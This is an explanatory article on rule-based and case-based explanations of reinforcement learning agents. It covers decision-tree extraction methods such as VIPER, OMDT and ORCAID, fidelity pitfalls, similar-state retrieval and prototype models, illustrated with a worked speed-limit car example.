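# Rule-Based and Case-Based Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Agents

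## What are rule-based and case-based explanations of a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, switch traffic lights and drive simulated cars. Developers now also use the method to build or fine-tune the large neural networks behind "agentic" AI systems, as Gyevnar and Towers (2025) note in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can act well without anyone being able to say why it acts that way. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain agents' actions, and its explanations can be rule-based or case-based. A rule-based explanation gives a general condition under which the agent takes an action. A case-based explanation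 gives one or more particular situations, real or typical, as the reason for a decision or as an illustration of it.

### How the agent learns, and why its choices are hard to read

Suppose the agent drives a car. At each step it observes a state, such as the car's speed, and chooses an action, such as accelerating or braking. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number calculated with a formula its designers wrote. The formula might add a little for each new section of road and subtract a lot for speeding. The policy is the agent's mapping from each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. A trajectory is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards from one stretch of behaviour.

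The agent is trained to maximize its total reward over time, so it may have to accept a poor reward at the next step. Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2021), in *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments*, write this total as R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. If γ is 0.9, a penalty of 100 that comes ten steps later counts as about 35.

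The action value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2026) describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, estimates these values from experience. After each move, it adds the reward to γ times the best action value in the new state, then moves its estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards that sum. The effect of a penalty therefore spreads back to the states that led to it. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

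This delay is one reason why the agent's choices are hard to interpret. The car may brake on an empty straight because of a penalty twenty steps ahead that neither the current state nor the current reward shows. Another reason is the way the agent stores action values. In a small problem, they fit into a table that anyone can read. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network whose output depends on many numerical weights, and no single weight need represent the speed limit. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) contrast deep networks with classical planning systems, in which the agent's goals are explicit.

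*STACHE* (2025) points out that cumulative reward does not reveal the logic behind an agent's individual actions. For example, a self-driving car that earns a high reward may brake because of the speed limit, or because of a lorry that happened to be in front of it in most of its training runs.

### The two formats

Sovrano and colleagues illustrate both types of explanation with a vehicle that has reached 75 where the speed limit is 50. The rule-based explanation is that any speed above 50 brings a penalty, and 75 is above 50. The case-based explanation is that another vehicle in a similar situation reached 74 and received a penalty.

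Strictly, both sentences explain a penalty, which is a fact about the road, rather than the agent's action. But they can easily be extended to explain the action. The car brakes because its speed is above 50, or because a similar car that reached 74 received a penalty. The rule covers speeds that nobody has recorded and gives the exact boundary. The case gives a concrete event, but the reader has to work out which similarity matters. The two cars had nearly the same speed, but perhaps they were also both driving in rain.

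Either format can be contrastive, meaning that it explains why the agent chose one action rather than another. A contrastive rule gives the threshold between the two actions, and a contrastive pair of cases shows one situation from each side of that threshold. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, built both kinds for a user study of insulin advice and called the case-based explanations "example-based", a common synonym. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, uses the terms "deductive" for rule-based explanations and "inductive" for case-based ones.

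Explanations can also be given to an agent, which is the subject of the paper where Sovrano and colleagues present their pair of speed-limit examples. They regard a safety constraint that engineers build into training as an implicit rule-based explanation of what not to do, and a human driver's demonstration as a case-based one. Their method sorts the agent's stored experiences by the rule that explains each reward, which turns rules into cases.

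Both formats are older than deep learning. In the 1970s AI researchers began to build rule-based systems, including expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and used them to derive, for instance, a diagnosis from a cluster of symptoms. Huber and colleagues trace the wish for such programs to explain their conclusions back to those early days. Case-based reasoning grew out of the work of Roger Schank and his students at Yale in the early 1980s. A case-based program retrieves a similar past problem, reuses its solution, revises it where it does not fit, and retains the result as a new case. It generalises only when a new problem arrives, whereas a program that learns rules generalises beforehand. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) reports that language-model agents have recently renewed interest in case-based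 reasoning. Expert systems and case-based programs reasoned with their rules and cases, but a neural network that drives a car need not contain either.

### A car with four recorded states

The following example uses invented numbers. The state consists only of the agent's speed. The agent accelerates at speeds up to 50 and brakes above 50, and its log contains four states.

| Speed | Q(accelerate) | Q(brake) | Action | State importance |
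|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9 | accelerate | 1 |
| 40 | 9 | 8 | accelerate | 1 |
| 48 | 8 | 7 | accelerate | 1 |
| 60 | −40 | 6 | brake | 46 |

State importance, in the last column, is the gap between the best and worst action values in a state: I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a). At speed 60, it is 6 − (−40) = 46. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses it to choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show people. In its own driving example, the choice of turn in a city matters little if taking the next one instead leads to a similar arrival time. The choice of whether to leave the highway matters more, because missing an exit can cause a long delay.

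Another definition, in *"I Don't Think So"* (Amitai and Amir, 2021), subtracts the second-best action value from the best, which makes no difference when there are only two actions. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) mentions one that subtracts the average instead. For the car, this gives 0.5 at the three lower speeds and 23 at speed 60, so the ranking stays the same.

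Amir and Amir themselves warn that the measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions. In a small Pac-Man game in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the high scores went to positions right beside the food, where one would not expect to guide the player. Low importance is also easy to misread. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) cautions that small differences can add up over time, since an action value assumes good play afterwards. Braking once at speed 20 loses the car 1 point, but braking at every low speed would leave it standing in the road and lose far more.

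The rule for this agent is "if the speed is above 50, brake; otherwise accelerate", and the cases are the rows of the table. The rows show only that the car switches from accelerating to braking somewhere between 48 and 60, so a reader needs a correct rule to know what it does at 55.

### What the format leaves open

An explanation's format is how it is organised, and it is independent of the medium. Van der Waa and colleagues make this distinction between an explanation's style, meaning its structure, and its form, such as text or picture. Ordinary users also seem to notice the distinction. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to lay people, many participants said that written rules and decision trees gave "basically the same information".

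An explanation drawn as a tree is not always rule-based. In a decision tree, each fork tests the state ("is the speed above 50?") and each end point is an action, so every path down the tree is an if-then rule. The method in *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) also produces a tree, but its branches are sampled actions and the simulated states that follow from them. These are particular futures, so the tree is much closer to a set of cases.

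Both rule-based and case-based explanations can be local, explaining one decision, or global, explaining the whole policy. "It brakes now because 60 is above 50" is a local rule-based explanation, and the full decision tree is a global one. *EUCA* recommends combining them by highlighting the clause that applies to the present situation within the complete rules. A local case-based explanation can show one similar past state. For a global one, researchers use a policy summary, a small set of clips or states that shows how the agent behaves overall.

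Explanations also differ in whether they are the policy itself or a separate model of it. Some agents learn a policy in a form that people can read directly, such as a set of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a short program. Others keep their neural network and are explained through a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the agent. Saulières counts 54 works on directly readable policies, of which 22 use rules or decision trees, and 34 works on surrogates, half of which use decision trees. Unlike rules that are the policy, a surrogate can disagree with the agent, so researchers measure its fidelity, usually as the share of states in which it picks the agent's action. Even a surrogate that matches the agent in every state has a limited scope because, as *ORCAID* (2026) observes, such models link individual states to actions and do not explain long-term behaviour or the influence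 of training.

Case-based explanations divide in the same way. An agent may decide by comparing each new state with stored prototypes, which are examples that each represent a class of situations. More often, the agent is an ordinary neural network, and someone explains its decision afterwards by finding a similar recorded state. That state did occur, but it may not have influenced the decision.

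### Explanations on the border

A counterfactual state is a situation close to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. For the car at speed 60, an example is the state "speed 50". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes how counterfactual methods generate this state, so it is an invented case rather than an entry in a log. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, likewise treats counterfactuals as a kind of example-based explanation.

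An invented case can contain errors that a recorded case cannot. Saulières reproduces two screens that different generators made for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent had moved right, and each generator had to produce a similar screen on which it would move left. Ms. Pac-Man is missing from one of the two screens. A good counterfactual, however, is close to the boundary where the agent's action changes, so a reader can learn nearly as much from "at 50 it would have accelerated" as from the rule.

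Some explanations are neither rules nor cases. A saliency map, for example, is a heat map over an image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the agent's choice. On a picture of the car's dashboard, it might highlight the speedometer, which shows the reader where to look but gives no threshold and no situation to compare. Reward decomposition, which splits an action value into parts such as "progress" and "fines", is also neither a rule nor a case. By contrast, video clips of important moments are cases, and decision trees are rules. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, name all four as examples of how varied the field's output is.

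### What an explanation may help with

Most proposals for explaining agents include no evidence that the explanations help people. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 included a user study. Researchers who do test their explanations have to decide what counts as help, such as whether users can name the factor that decided an action, predict actions, identify the agent's goal, know when to distrust the agent, or change its behaviour.

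Naming the factor behind an agent's action is not quite the same skill as predicting the action. Someone may know that speed decides whether the car brakes but wrongly place the threshold at 55, and so be wrong about what happens at 52. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore define understanding as knowing both how a system behaves in a new situation and why. Prediction is easy to test, since the experimenter only has to compare a person's answer with the agent's action, but its practical value is less certain. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an agent commonly takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal, and that explanations of single steps may not be enough for people to understand the larger plan.

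Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, argue that because training optimises cumulative reward, a test should check whether people can identify the reward an agent is pursuing. They train several agents in the same environment on different rewards and have people pick the right goal from a list. The car example shows why this test is harder. The car might brake above 50 to avoid fines or to save fuel. Both goals fit all four rows of the table and lead to different behaviour only when the limit rises to 80.

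Knowing when to distrust an agent matters most to the person who has to take over from it. Amir and Amir argue that someone who can anticipate how a self-driving car will behave is better prepared to step in where it may fail. But an explanation can also make it harder to know when to distrust an agent, by persuading people to follow its advice whether or not the advice is correct. Van der Waa and colleagues call this capacity persuasive power and measure it separately from understanding.

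The most demanding test of whether someone understands an agent is whether they can repair it. Rachum and colleagues argue that a person understands a mechanism if they can fix it when it breaks. They contrast this with three other ideas of understanding an agent: feeling that one understands it, having a simpler model with similar results, and being able to predict its outputs. The car in the example needs a repair because it observes only its speed, so it will pass a school at 50 where the limit is 30. If the agent runs on explicit rules, a developer could add the local limit to the state and rewrite the rule's condition. If it runs on a neural network, the developer would also add the limit to the state, but would then retrain the network on experiences that include penalties in 30 zones.

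## How are rules extracted from a trained agent, and how far can they be trusted?

A developer extracts rules from a trained neural network by training a surrogate, usually a decision tree, to imitate it. The network can stay in use, whereas an agent that learns its policy as rules from the start would have to replace it.

### How VIPER fits a tree to a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that much later work on extracted trees uses as its point of comparison. Their main aim was verification, because software can check every path of a tree, whereas checking a large network is slow and often impractical. VIPER starts from the trained network and its action values, and works in rounds:

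1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network acts instead.
2. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to a data set that keeps the states from all earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from this data set, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s,a). V(s) is the total future reward the network can expect from state s, so the weight is what the worst possible action would cost.
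4. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one comparison at a time.
5. Repeat, then compare the trees from all rounds and keep the best one.

If an agent always takes the highest-valued action, V(s) = max Q(s,a), and the weight in step 3 equals the state importance that Amir and Amir use to select video clips. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as the action value. The weight then depends on how improbable the worst action is, which may not reflect how much reward is at stake.

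Steps 1 and 2 come from an older imitation method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several agents acting together, calls the labelled states "relabeled experiences". The tree chose the action that moved the car, but the data set records the network's choice. Running the tree reveals the states that its own mistakes lead to, and the network's labels show how to recover from them. Recording the network's own drives and fitting a tree once would be simpler, but that log would contain only the situations that good driving leads to. Because the tree copies imperfectly, it would eventually drift towards the verge or stop in the road. The log would have no examples of what to do there, so one mistake would lead to another.

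There is also an exact reason for using the tree's own states. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for a task of fixed length without discounting,

return of the network − return of the tree = expected sum of [V(s) − Q(s, tree's action)] over the tree's own run.

Each term is the reward lost by taking the tree's action instead of the network's, and it is zero wherever the tree's action is as good. The sum covers only states that the tree reaches, so mistakes in states that only the network reaches add nothing to it. VIPER's weight uses the worst action instead of the tree's, so it can exaggerate the effect of a mild mistake in a task with many actions.

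DAgger, by contrast, counts every disagreement equally, which can favour the worse policy. In an example by Bastani and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A door just before the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end gives 29.5. The best policy walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy at only one step but misses the door and earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns 29.5.

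The weights also made trees smaller. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from a network that played the Atari game Pong, using the position and motion of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of pixels. VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a weighted imitator can lose, but the proof requires a convex training loss. Decision trees do not have one, so the proof does not cover VIPER, even though it uses the weighting.

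### What the method does with four states

The car from the earlier example accelerates at speeds up to 50 and brakes above that. Its log contains the speeds 20, 40, 48 and 60, with state importances of 1, 1, 1 and 46.

A tree with no forks has to choose the same action at every speed. "Always accelerate" differs from the agent's choice only at 60, which is 25% of the states. But that state has 46 of the total importance of 49, so this one mistake accounts for 94% of the possible weighted error. "Always brake" is wrong in the other three states, but they account for only 3/49, or 6%. Based on the weights alone, the tree should always brake.

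But a car that always brakes eventually stops, and the log has no records at speed 0. VIPER's next round would run this tree and record the stopped car repeatedly, each time with the label "accelerate". If the importance at speed 0 is also 1, 44 such records raise the weighted error of "always brake" to 47, above the 46 for "always accelerate".

A tree with one fork can do better. CART normally places a threshold midway between neighbouring recorded values, so here it splits at 54. The tree matches the agent in all four states, with a fidelity of 100% and a weighted error of zero. It is still wrong between 50 and 54, where it accelerates and the agent brakes. The weights cannot correct this, because the tree makes no mistakes on the recorded states.

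Running the tree can correct a misplaced threshold. When the tree drives, the car accelerates past 50, and if VIPER records it at 52, the agent labels that state "brake". The new threshold is the midpoint between 48 and 52, which is 50. A record at 53 would have given 50.5. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which states it was computed on. A tree can score 100% on the agent's log and still misplace the threshold the reader most wants to know.

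### Policies that are rules from the start

A tree small enough to read may be unable to copy a complicated policy. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore search directly for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward, without copying a teacher policy. Their method, OMDT, writes the task and the tree as a single optimisation problem. The unknowns are the input and threshold at each fork, the action at each leaf, and how often the policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies must obey the task's transition probabilities, and the policy can only take the action at the leaf that each state reaches. A solver then maximises the reward, weighted by the frequencies. If it finishes, it also proves that no tree of that size can earn more reward.

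Vos and Verwer limit their OMDT trees to a depth of three, which allows at most seven forks and eight leaves. These trees came close to the optimal return in eight of 13 small tasks. In one of these, a robot has to cross a 5×5×5 grid and may disappear in any cell. A tool called dtcontrol, which reproduces an optimal policy exactly, needed a tree with 68 forks, while OMDT's tree performed equally well with seven. VIPER also reached the optimal return on this task with a tree of depth three, so the reduction in size came from no longer copying every action and did not depend on OMDT's search.

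The search made a large difference on Frozenlake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. On the 12×12 version, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's scored 0.68, where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal play. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side of the grid. VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the actions there, although its own tree never reached that side, and it could not avoid the holes on the left. More rounds would not have solved the problem. In theory, imitation is guaranteed to give a good result only if the student can represent everything the teacher does.

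OMDT needs the full transition probabilities and rewards, whereas VIPER can work with a simulator. The solver's running time can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem. On tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, a task with 2,424 states, OMDT had reached only 0.43 after two hours, compared with 0.80 for VIPER. OMDT's trees also don't explain an existing agent, because a seven-fork tree can earn as much reward as a neural network while taking different actions.

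Rules can also work together instead of dividing the states among themselves. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give each action its own set of if-then rules. Every rule has a weight, and the action value is the sum of the weights of all rules whose conditions hold:

Q(s,a) = β₁φ₁(s) + β₂φ₂(s) + …

where φ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For the car, "accelerate" could start at 9 and lose 49 if the speed is above 50, while "brake" could start at 8 and lose 2 under the same condition. At 40 the values are 9 and 8, so the car accelerates. At 60 they are −40 and 6, so it brakes. These rules show how much is at stake as well as what the car does.

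The agent learns the rules from its replay buffer, the store of its past experiences. It repeatedly drops the rule with the smallest weight, adds the one that best reduces the remaining error and recalculates all the weights. Yang and colleagues report that their rule ensembles matched or beat standard deep-learning agents on seven classic tasks. In a larger ensemble, however, no single rule determines the action, so a reader has to add up the weights for every action to know which one the agent will choose.

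### Rules written by a language model

In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules. At each step, it receives a description of the current state and proposes five candidate rules. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks one. The language model then chooses an action that follows the rule, and afterwards writes an explanation for the user.

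One task is to decide when a health authority should issue its limited number of heat warnings each season. An example rule is to issue a warning if at least three remain and the heat index is above 105°F. The other tasks are to decide which patients should wear a limited number of monitoring devices.

After 2,000 training steps, the system received more reward than PPO, a standard deep-learning method, in all three simulated environments. With 50 times as many steps, PPO did better than the system in the two patient-monitoring environments but still did worse in the heat-warning environment.

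Tec and colleagues also surveyed 40 people. Participants saw a task, a state and two actions with their explanations, one from this system and one from a language model that reasoned step by step without the trained rule selector. They could prefer either explanation or neither, and they favoured the rule-based system in both domains. The survey measured only preference, not whether participants could predict an action. Participants also compared explanations written after the action, rather than the rules themselves.

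The rules in this system also constrain the agent less than a decision tree does. A tree applies the same conditions in every state, but here the language model writes new candidate rules each time, so a user who has read one rule cannot be sure it will apply later. A neural network then chooses among the five candidates, so part of the decision is still hard to inspect.

Training for reward alone also does not favour informative rules. Tec and colleagues add a bonus to the reward based on a language model's answers to three questions: whether the rule is enough to infer the best action, whether it gives enough detail about why it applies, and whether it is compatible with the action taken. When they removed the bonus in the heat-warning task, the reward from the environment held steady, but the scores on the first two questions fell sharply. The answer to the third was always yes, so it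 did not distinguish good rules from vague ones.

### Extraction methods from 2026

VIPER's trees choose from a fixed list of actions. A robot that sets the force of a motor chooses from a continuous range, so a tree with a constant in each leaf needs a new leaf for every small change in force. *ORCAID* addresses this by putting a linear formula for the action in each leaf and allowing forks to compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. For example, one condition in the rules for a swinging pendulum is that 0.24 times the sideways displacement of the tip plus 0.97 times the angular velocity is at least 0.60.

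The method first groups similar states from the network's runs so that common situations do not dominate. It adds a little random noise to the centre of each group and records the network's action there. It grows a tree from these samples, then merges neighbouring regions if a single formula fits both. It then runs the surrogate, as VIPER does, and adds to the training data the states where the surrogate's actions differ strongly from the network's.

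*ORCAID* reports results for nine control tasks, four of which appear below. The ordinary trees were trained using the same kind of repeated data collection. Return is given as a percentage of the network's return. Error is the mean squared difference from the network's actions on test data, and size is the number of conditions and coefficients in the model.

| Task | *ORCAID*: return | Error | Size | Ordinary tree: return | Error | Size |
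|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 0.017 | 24 | 99% | 0.020 | 185 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 0.059 | 62 | 95% | 0.058 | 2,384 |
| Hopper | 89% | 0.051 | 720 | 17% | 0.056 | 4,238 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% | 0.051 | 3,215 | 47% | 0.072 | 6,032 |

The reduction in size is large, but counting conditions and coefficients doesn't capture how much harder a weighted sum of five inputs is to understand than "speed above 50". Six language models rated the surrogates for clarity and generally preferred *ORCAID*'s, but no people rated them. The rules for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, have 3,215 conditions and coefficients, which is too many to read.

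Surrogates with similar average errors can perform very differently. On Hopper, a simulated robot that hops on one leg, the two surrogates were almost equally close to the network's actions, but one earned 89% of the network's return and the other 17%. Small deviations add up over a run and carry the robot into states that the network would have avoided.

*ORCAID* also offers a more practical test of its rules. The swimmer's body is symmetrical, so a rule for one side should work in mirror image on the other. The test replaces the network's actions with those given by mirrored rules and checks whether the return improves. The best mirrored rule raised the return by 4.2%, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry.

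In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extend rule extraction to agents whose only input is screen images. They run a trained agent for 1,000 episodes and use a neural network to reduce each image to 16 numbers. They then fit three kinds of surrogate to the agent's actions: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each action. They also compute SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, but do not use them to fit the surrogates.

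In the video games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, the trees scored about as well as the agents trained with PPO and with DQN, a form of deep Q-learning. The results for a third training method, A2C, are uninformative even though they look better, because those agents repeated one action throughout and a tree with a single leaf copied them perfectly.

The third task was LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft and observes physical quantities such as its speed and angle. Here the model with higher fidelity had the lower return. For the DQN agent, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression matched the agent in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one.

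That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the agent, but it is backwards if the surrogate is meant to explain the agent, since a model that earns twice as much is plainly behaving differently. The tree's poor landing record may also have a simpler cause, which is that *ReShap* fits its surrogates once, to states from the agent's own episodes. It omits the rounds in which VIPER runs the tree and collects the states it reaches.

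### Trees that are too large to read

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats VIPER's trees as explainable because one can always list the conditions that led to an action. It does not treat deep trees as interpretable, which would require that a person could work out the action by hand. Bastani and colleagues' tree for Half Cheetah had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network.

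A decision tree's size matters less for a local explanation, which covers a single decision. When Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on Pong, they limited the trees to a depth of 16, so a reader could follow the path to any one decision through at most 16 comparisons. But following one path doesn't reveal what happens on the hundreds of others, and a small change in the ball's position may lead down a different one.

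Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distil each network into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves and try three ways of pruning it. Two use only the tree and its training data. One of these limits the depth, and the other stops splitting where nearly all the states already share an action. The third method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes the least visited nodes in batches. After every cut, it runs the tree again. If the return has dropped too far, it restores the batch and tries removing half as many nodes.

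The check on return is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. In the car's log, one state is above 50 and three are below, yet that one state has nearly all the importance. Pruning with this check gave the best results on most tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the last pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance.

Results were less consistent on harder tasks. In a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the tree with 1,024 leaves achieved 90% of the network's return, the tree with 116 leaves 52%, and the tree with 32 leaves 78%. Part of this variation is probably noise, since average returns were between 138 and 237 points, with standard deviations from about 90 to 165. In Half Cheetah, even the unpruned tree scored only 5,023 points, compared with the network's 8,898.

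Ringer and Tokic accept or reject each pruning step by its effect on return, without checking whether the tree still acts like the network. In the standard LunarLander task, the unpruned tree scored 233 and the network 149. They suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. This helps a developer who wants a better lander, but the tree is less useful for finding out why the network lands badly, because it has already lost some of the behaviour that needed explaining. They also measure interpretability by the number of leaves, without a user study, and acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

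### The right action for the wrong reason

Suppose the network also receives the car's engine speed, and the car stayed in the same gear on every recorded drive. Road speed and engine speed then rise and fall together. A tree with the rule "brake above 3,000 revolutions per minute" could match the network in every recorded state, even if the network's action depends only on road speed. Because the engine turns faster in a low gear, someone reading the tree would wrongly expect the car to brake at 30 in that gear.

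CART cannot prevent this, because it picks whichever comparison best separates the actions in its sample. Higher fidelity on the same drives would not reveal the problem. The developer has to query the network in states that break the usual correlation between the two inputs, such as a low road speed with a high engine speed. *ORCAID* creates some states like this by adding noise separately to each continuous input in its sampled states, but the noise is small. Some combinations may also be impossible in the real environment, in which case the network's action there does not matter.

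A surrogate can also have faults that the agent lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes from a neural network that played a simplified game of Pong. Both scored perfectly in test games. But a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a fork to the tree and, separately, by lengthening the paddle, and proved each time that the tree would never lose.

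That proof holds only for the tree. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other losing positions. Such proofs are a good reason to let the tree play instead of the network. The tree's rules are then the policy itself, so fidelity is no longer a concern. If the network keeps playing, the tree's faults and guarantees do not carry over to it.

Researchers sometimes show readers different rules from the ones they tested. Qian and colleagues cut their trees to a depth of three to keep the diagrams legible, but the fidelity and return they report are for the full trees. A reader who follows a shortened tree may stop at a leaf where the full tree has several more conditions and leads to a different action.

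Even a small, faithful tree is hard to understand if its inputs are unclear. In LunarLander, the first fork in the tree for the PPO agent tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, which a reader can picture as a descending spacecraft. In Ms. Pac-Man, the first fork tests whether F13, one of the 16 numbers that the neural network computes from the screen, is at most 0.81. Nobody knows what F13 stands for. It might respond to a nearby ghost, a row of pellets or some combination of things that has no name.

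Qian and colleagues used a language model to turn such paths into plain English. For one state, it wrote that the agent took action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. This sentence is grammatical and matches the tree, but it does not mention any object in the game, such as a ghost, a pellet or a wall.

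## How are example situations chosen to explain an agent?

A recorded screen from Ms. Pac-Man shows the ghosts, pellets and walls that a rule about F13 leaves out. But an agent passes through thousands of screens and a person can study only a few, so a case-based explanation depends on how someone picks them. One method retrieves a past state that resembles the present one. Another builds a model that chooses actions by comparing states with stored prototypes. A third shows clips of the moments when the choice of action mattered most.

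### Retrieving a similar past state

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, describes a retrieval method called the Dataset Similarity Explanation. It needs a library of recorded observations, each with the action the agent took, and an encoder, which is a function that turns an observation into a list of numbers. The procedure has four steps:

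1. Encode the present observation and every observation in the library.
2. Find the record whose numbers are closest to the present ones, measured by straight-line (Euclidean) distance.
3. Play a video of what the agent did over the next n steps after that record.
4. To show a second possible future, exclude all records within n steps of the first match and search again.

For a user survey on three Atari games, Towers used a library of 60,000 records and showed two clips per decision, each 50 steps (five seconds) long. A second clip is useful because both the game and the agent can behave randomly, so the same situation can develop in more than one way. The method assumes that an agent with a fixed policy will act as it did before in similar situations.

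Which situations count as similar then depends on the encoder. Comparing raw pixels would work badly, since the ball in Breakout covers only a few of them. Towers instead takes the activations of a hidden layer in the agent's network, the intermediate numbers it computes between the screen and the action values, and compresses them with two standard techniques, PCA and t-SNE. A later chapter of the thesis replaces these with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input in a way that allows the input to be reconstructed. If the input is the screen, an autoencoder keeps the information required to redraw it, whether or not the agent uses that information.

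A clip of fixed length may also stop before the agent has finished what it was doing. Towers therefore tried grouping the records into skills, such as moving left to hit the ball, and showing a complete example of the current skill. The clustering algorithm that found the skills was the weak point. Towers tested it by scoring how well the action sequences of two examples aligned, from 0 to 1. For Breakout skills labelled by hand, two examples of the same skill scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on average, and examples of different skills between 0.33 and 0.41. With the algorithm's labels, examples of one skill matched those of another skill (0.64) better than they matched each other (0.60), so a clip meant to show the agent's current skill may show a different one.

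### When the nearest case shows the wrong action

The car from the earlier sections accelerates at speeds up to 50 and brakes above that. Its log contains the speeds 20, 40, 48 and 60. Suppose the car now brakes at 53. The nearest record is 48, which is 5 away, while 60 is 7 away. The car accelerated at 48, so the retrieved case shows the opposite of the decision it is meant to explain.

A clip may help where a single record does not. If the four records come from one drive, in that order, a clip that starts at 48 continues to 60 and shows the car braking.

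Another remedy is to measure similarity by what the network computes. Suppose its estimates for accelerating and braking are −30 and 6 at speed 53, 8 and 7 at speed 48, and −40 and 6 at speed 60. The distance between these pairs of estimates is about 38 from 53 to 48 but only 10 from 53 to 60, so the search returns the case at speed 60, in which the car brakes.

The developer could also show the nearest record with the same action, which is again 60, together with the nearest record with the other action, which is 48. With this contrastive pair, the reader still has to guess where between the two speeds the car switches. Someone who guesses the midpoint, 54, will wrongly expect the car to accelerate at 53, which is the same error as the one-fork tree's in the previous section.

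Cases at speeds of 50 and 51 would give the reader almost the whole rule, because the car observes only its speed. If it also observed rain, traffic and the slope of the road, two cases would usually differ in several of these, and the reader would have to work out which difference changed the action.

### Prototypes that take part in the decision

Retrieval finds a case after the agent has chosen its action, whereas a prototype model calculates the action by comparing the current situation with example situations. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model as a surrogate. The original agent keeps playing, and the surrogate learns to imitate it from 30,000 recorded states and actions.

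ProtoX encodes the current state, measures its distance d to each prototype and converts the distance into a similarity of exp(−0.05d). The similarity is 1 for an exact match and about 0.61 at a distance of 10. For each action, ProtoX multiplies each prototype's similarity by its weight for that action and adds the results to get an evidence score. It predicts the action with the highest score. In one example, Mario stands in front of a pipe and the agent jumps to the right. The explanation shows earlier jumps over a pipe, towards a brick and over a hole, with a total evidence score of 27.8.

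The prototypes start as lists of numbers that training can change freely, so they may not correspond to any possible screen. Every 25 passes through the training data, ProtoX replaces each prototype with the encoding of the nearest recorded state. Many end up with the same state and can be merged. Merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17 for the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Ragodos and colleagues measured fidelity on 10,000 states from the agent's play, and again on states where the agent's action differed from its previous one.

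| Game | Prototypes | Fidelity, all states | Fidelity where the action changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 84% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 87% |
| Super Mario Bros. 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 94% |
| Super Mario Bros. 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 89% |

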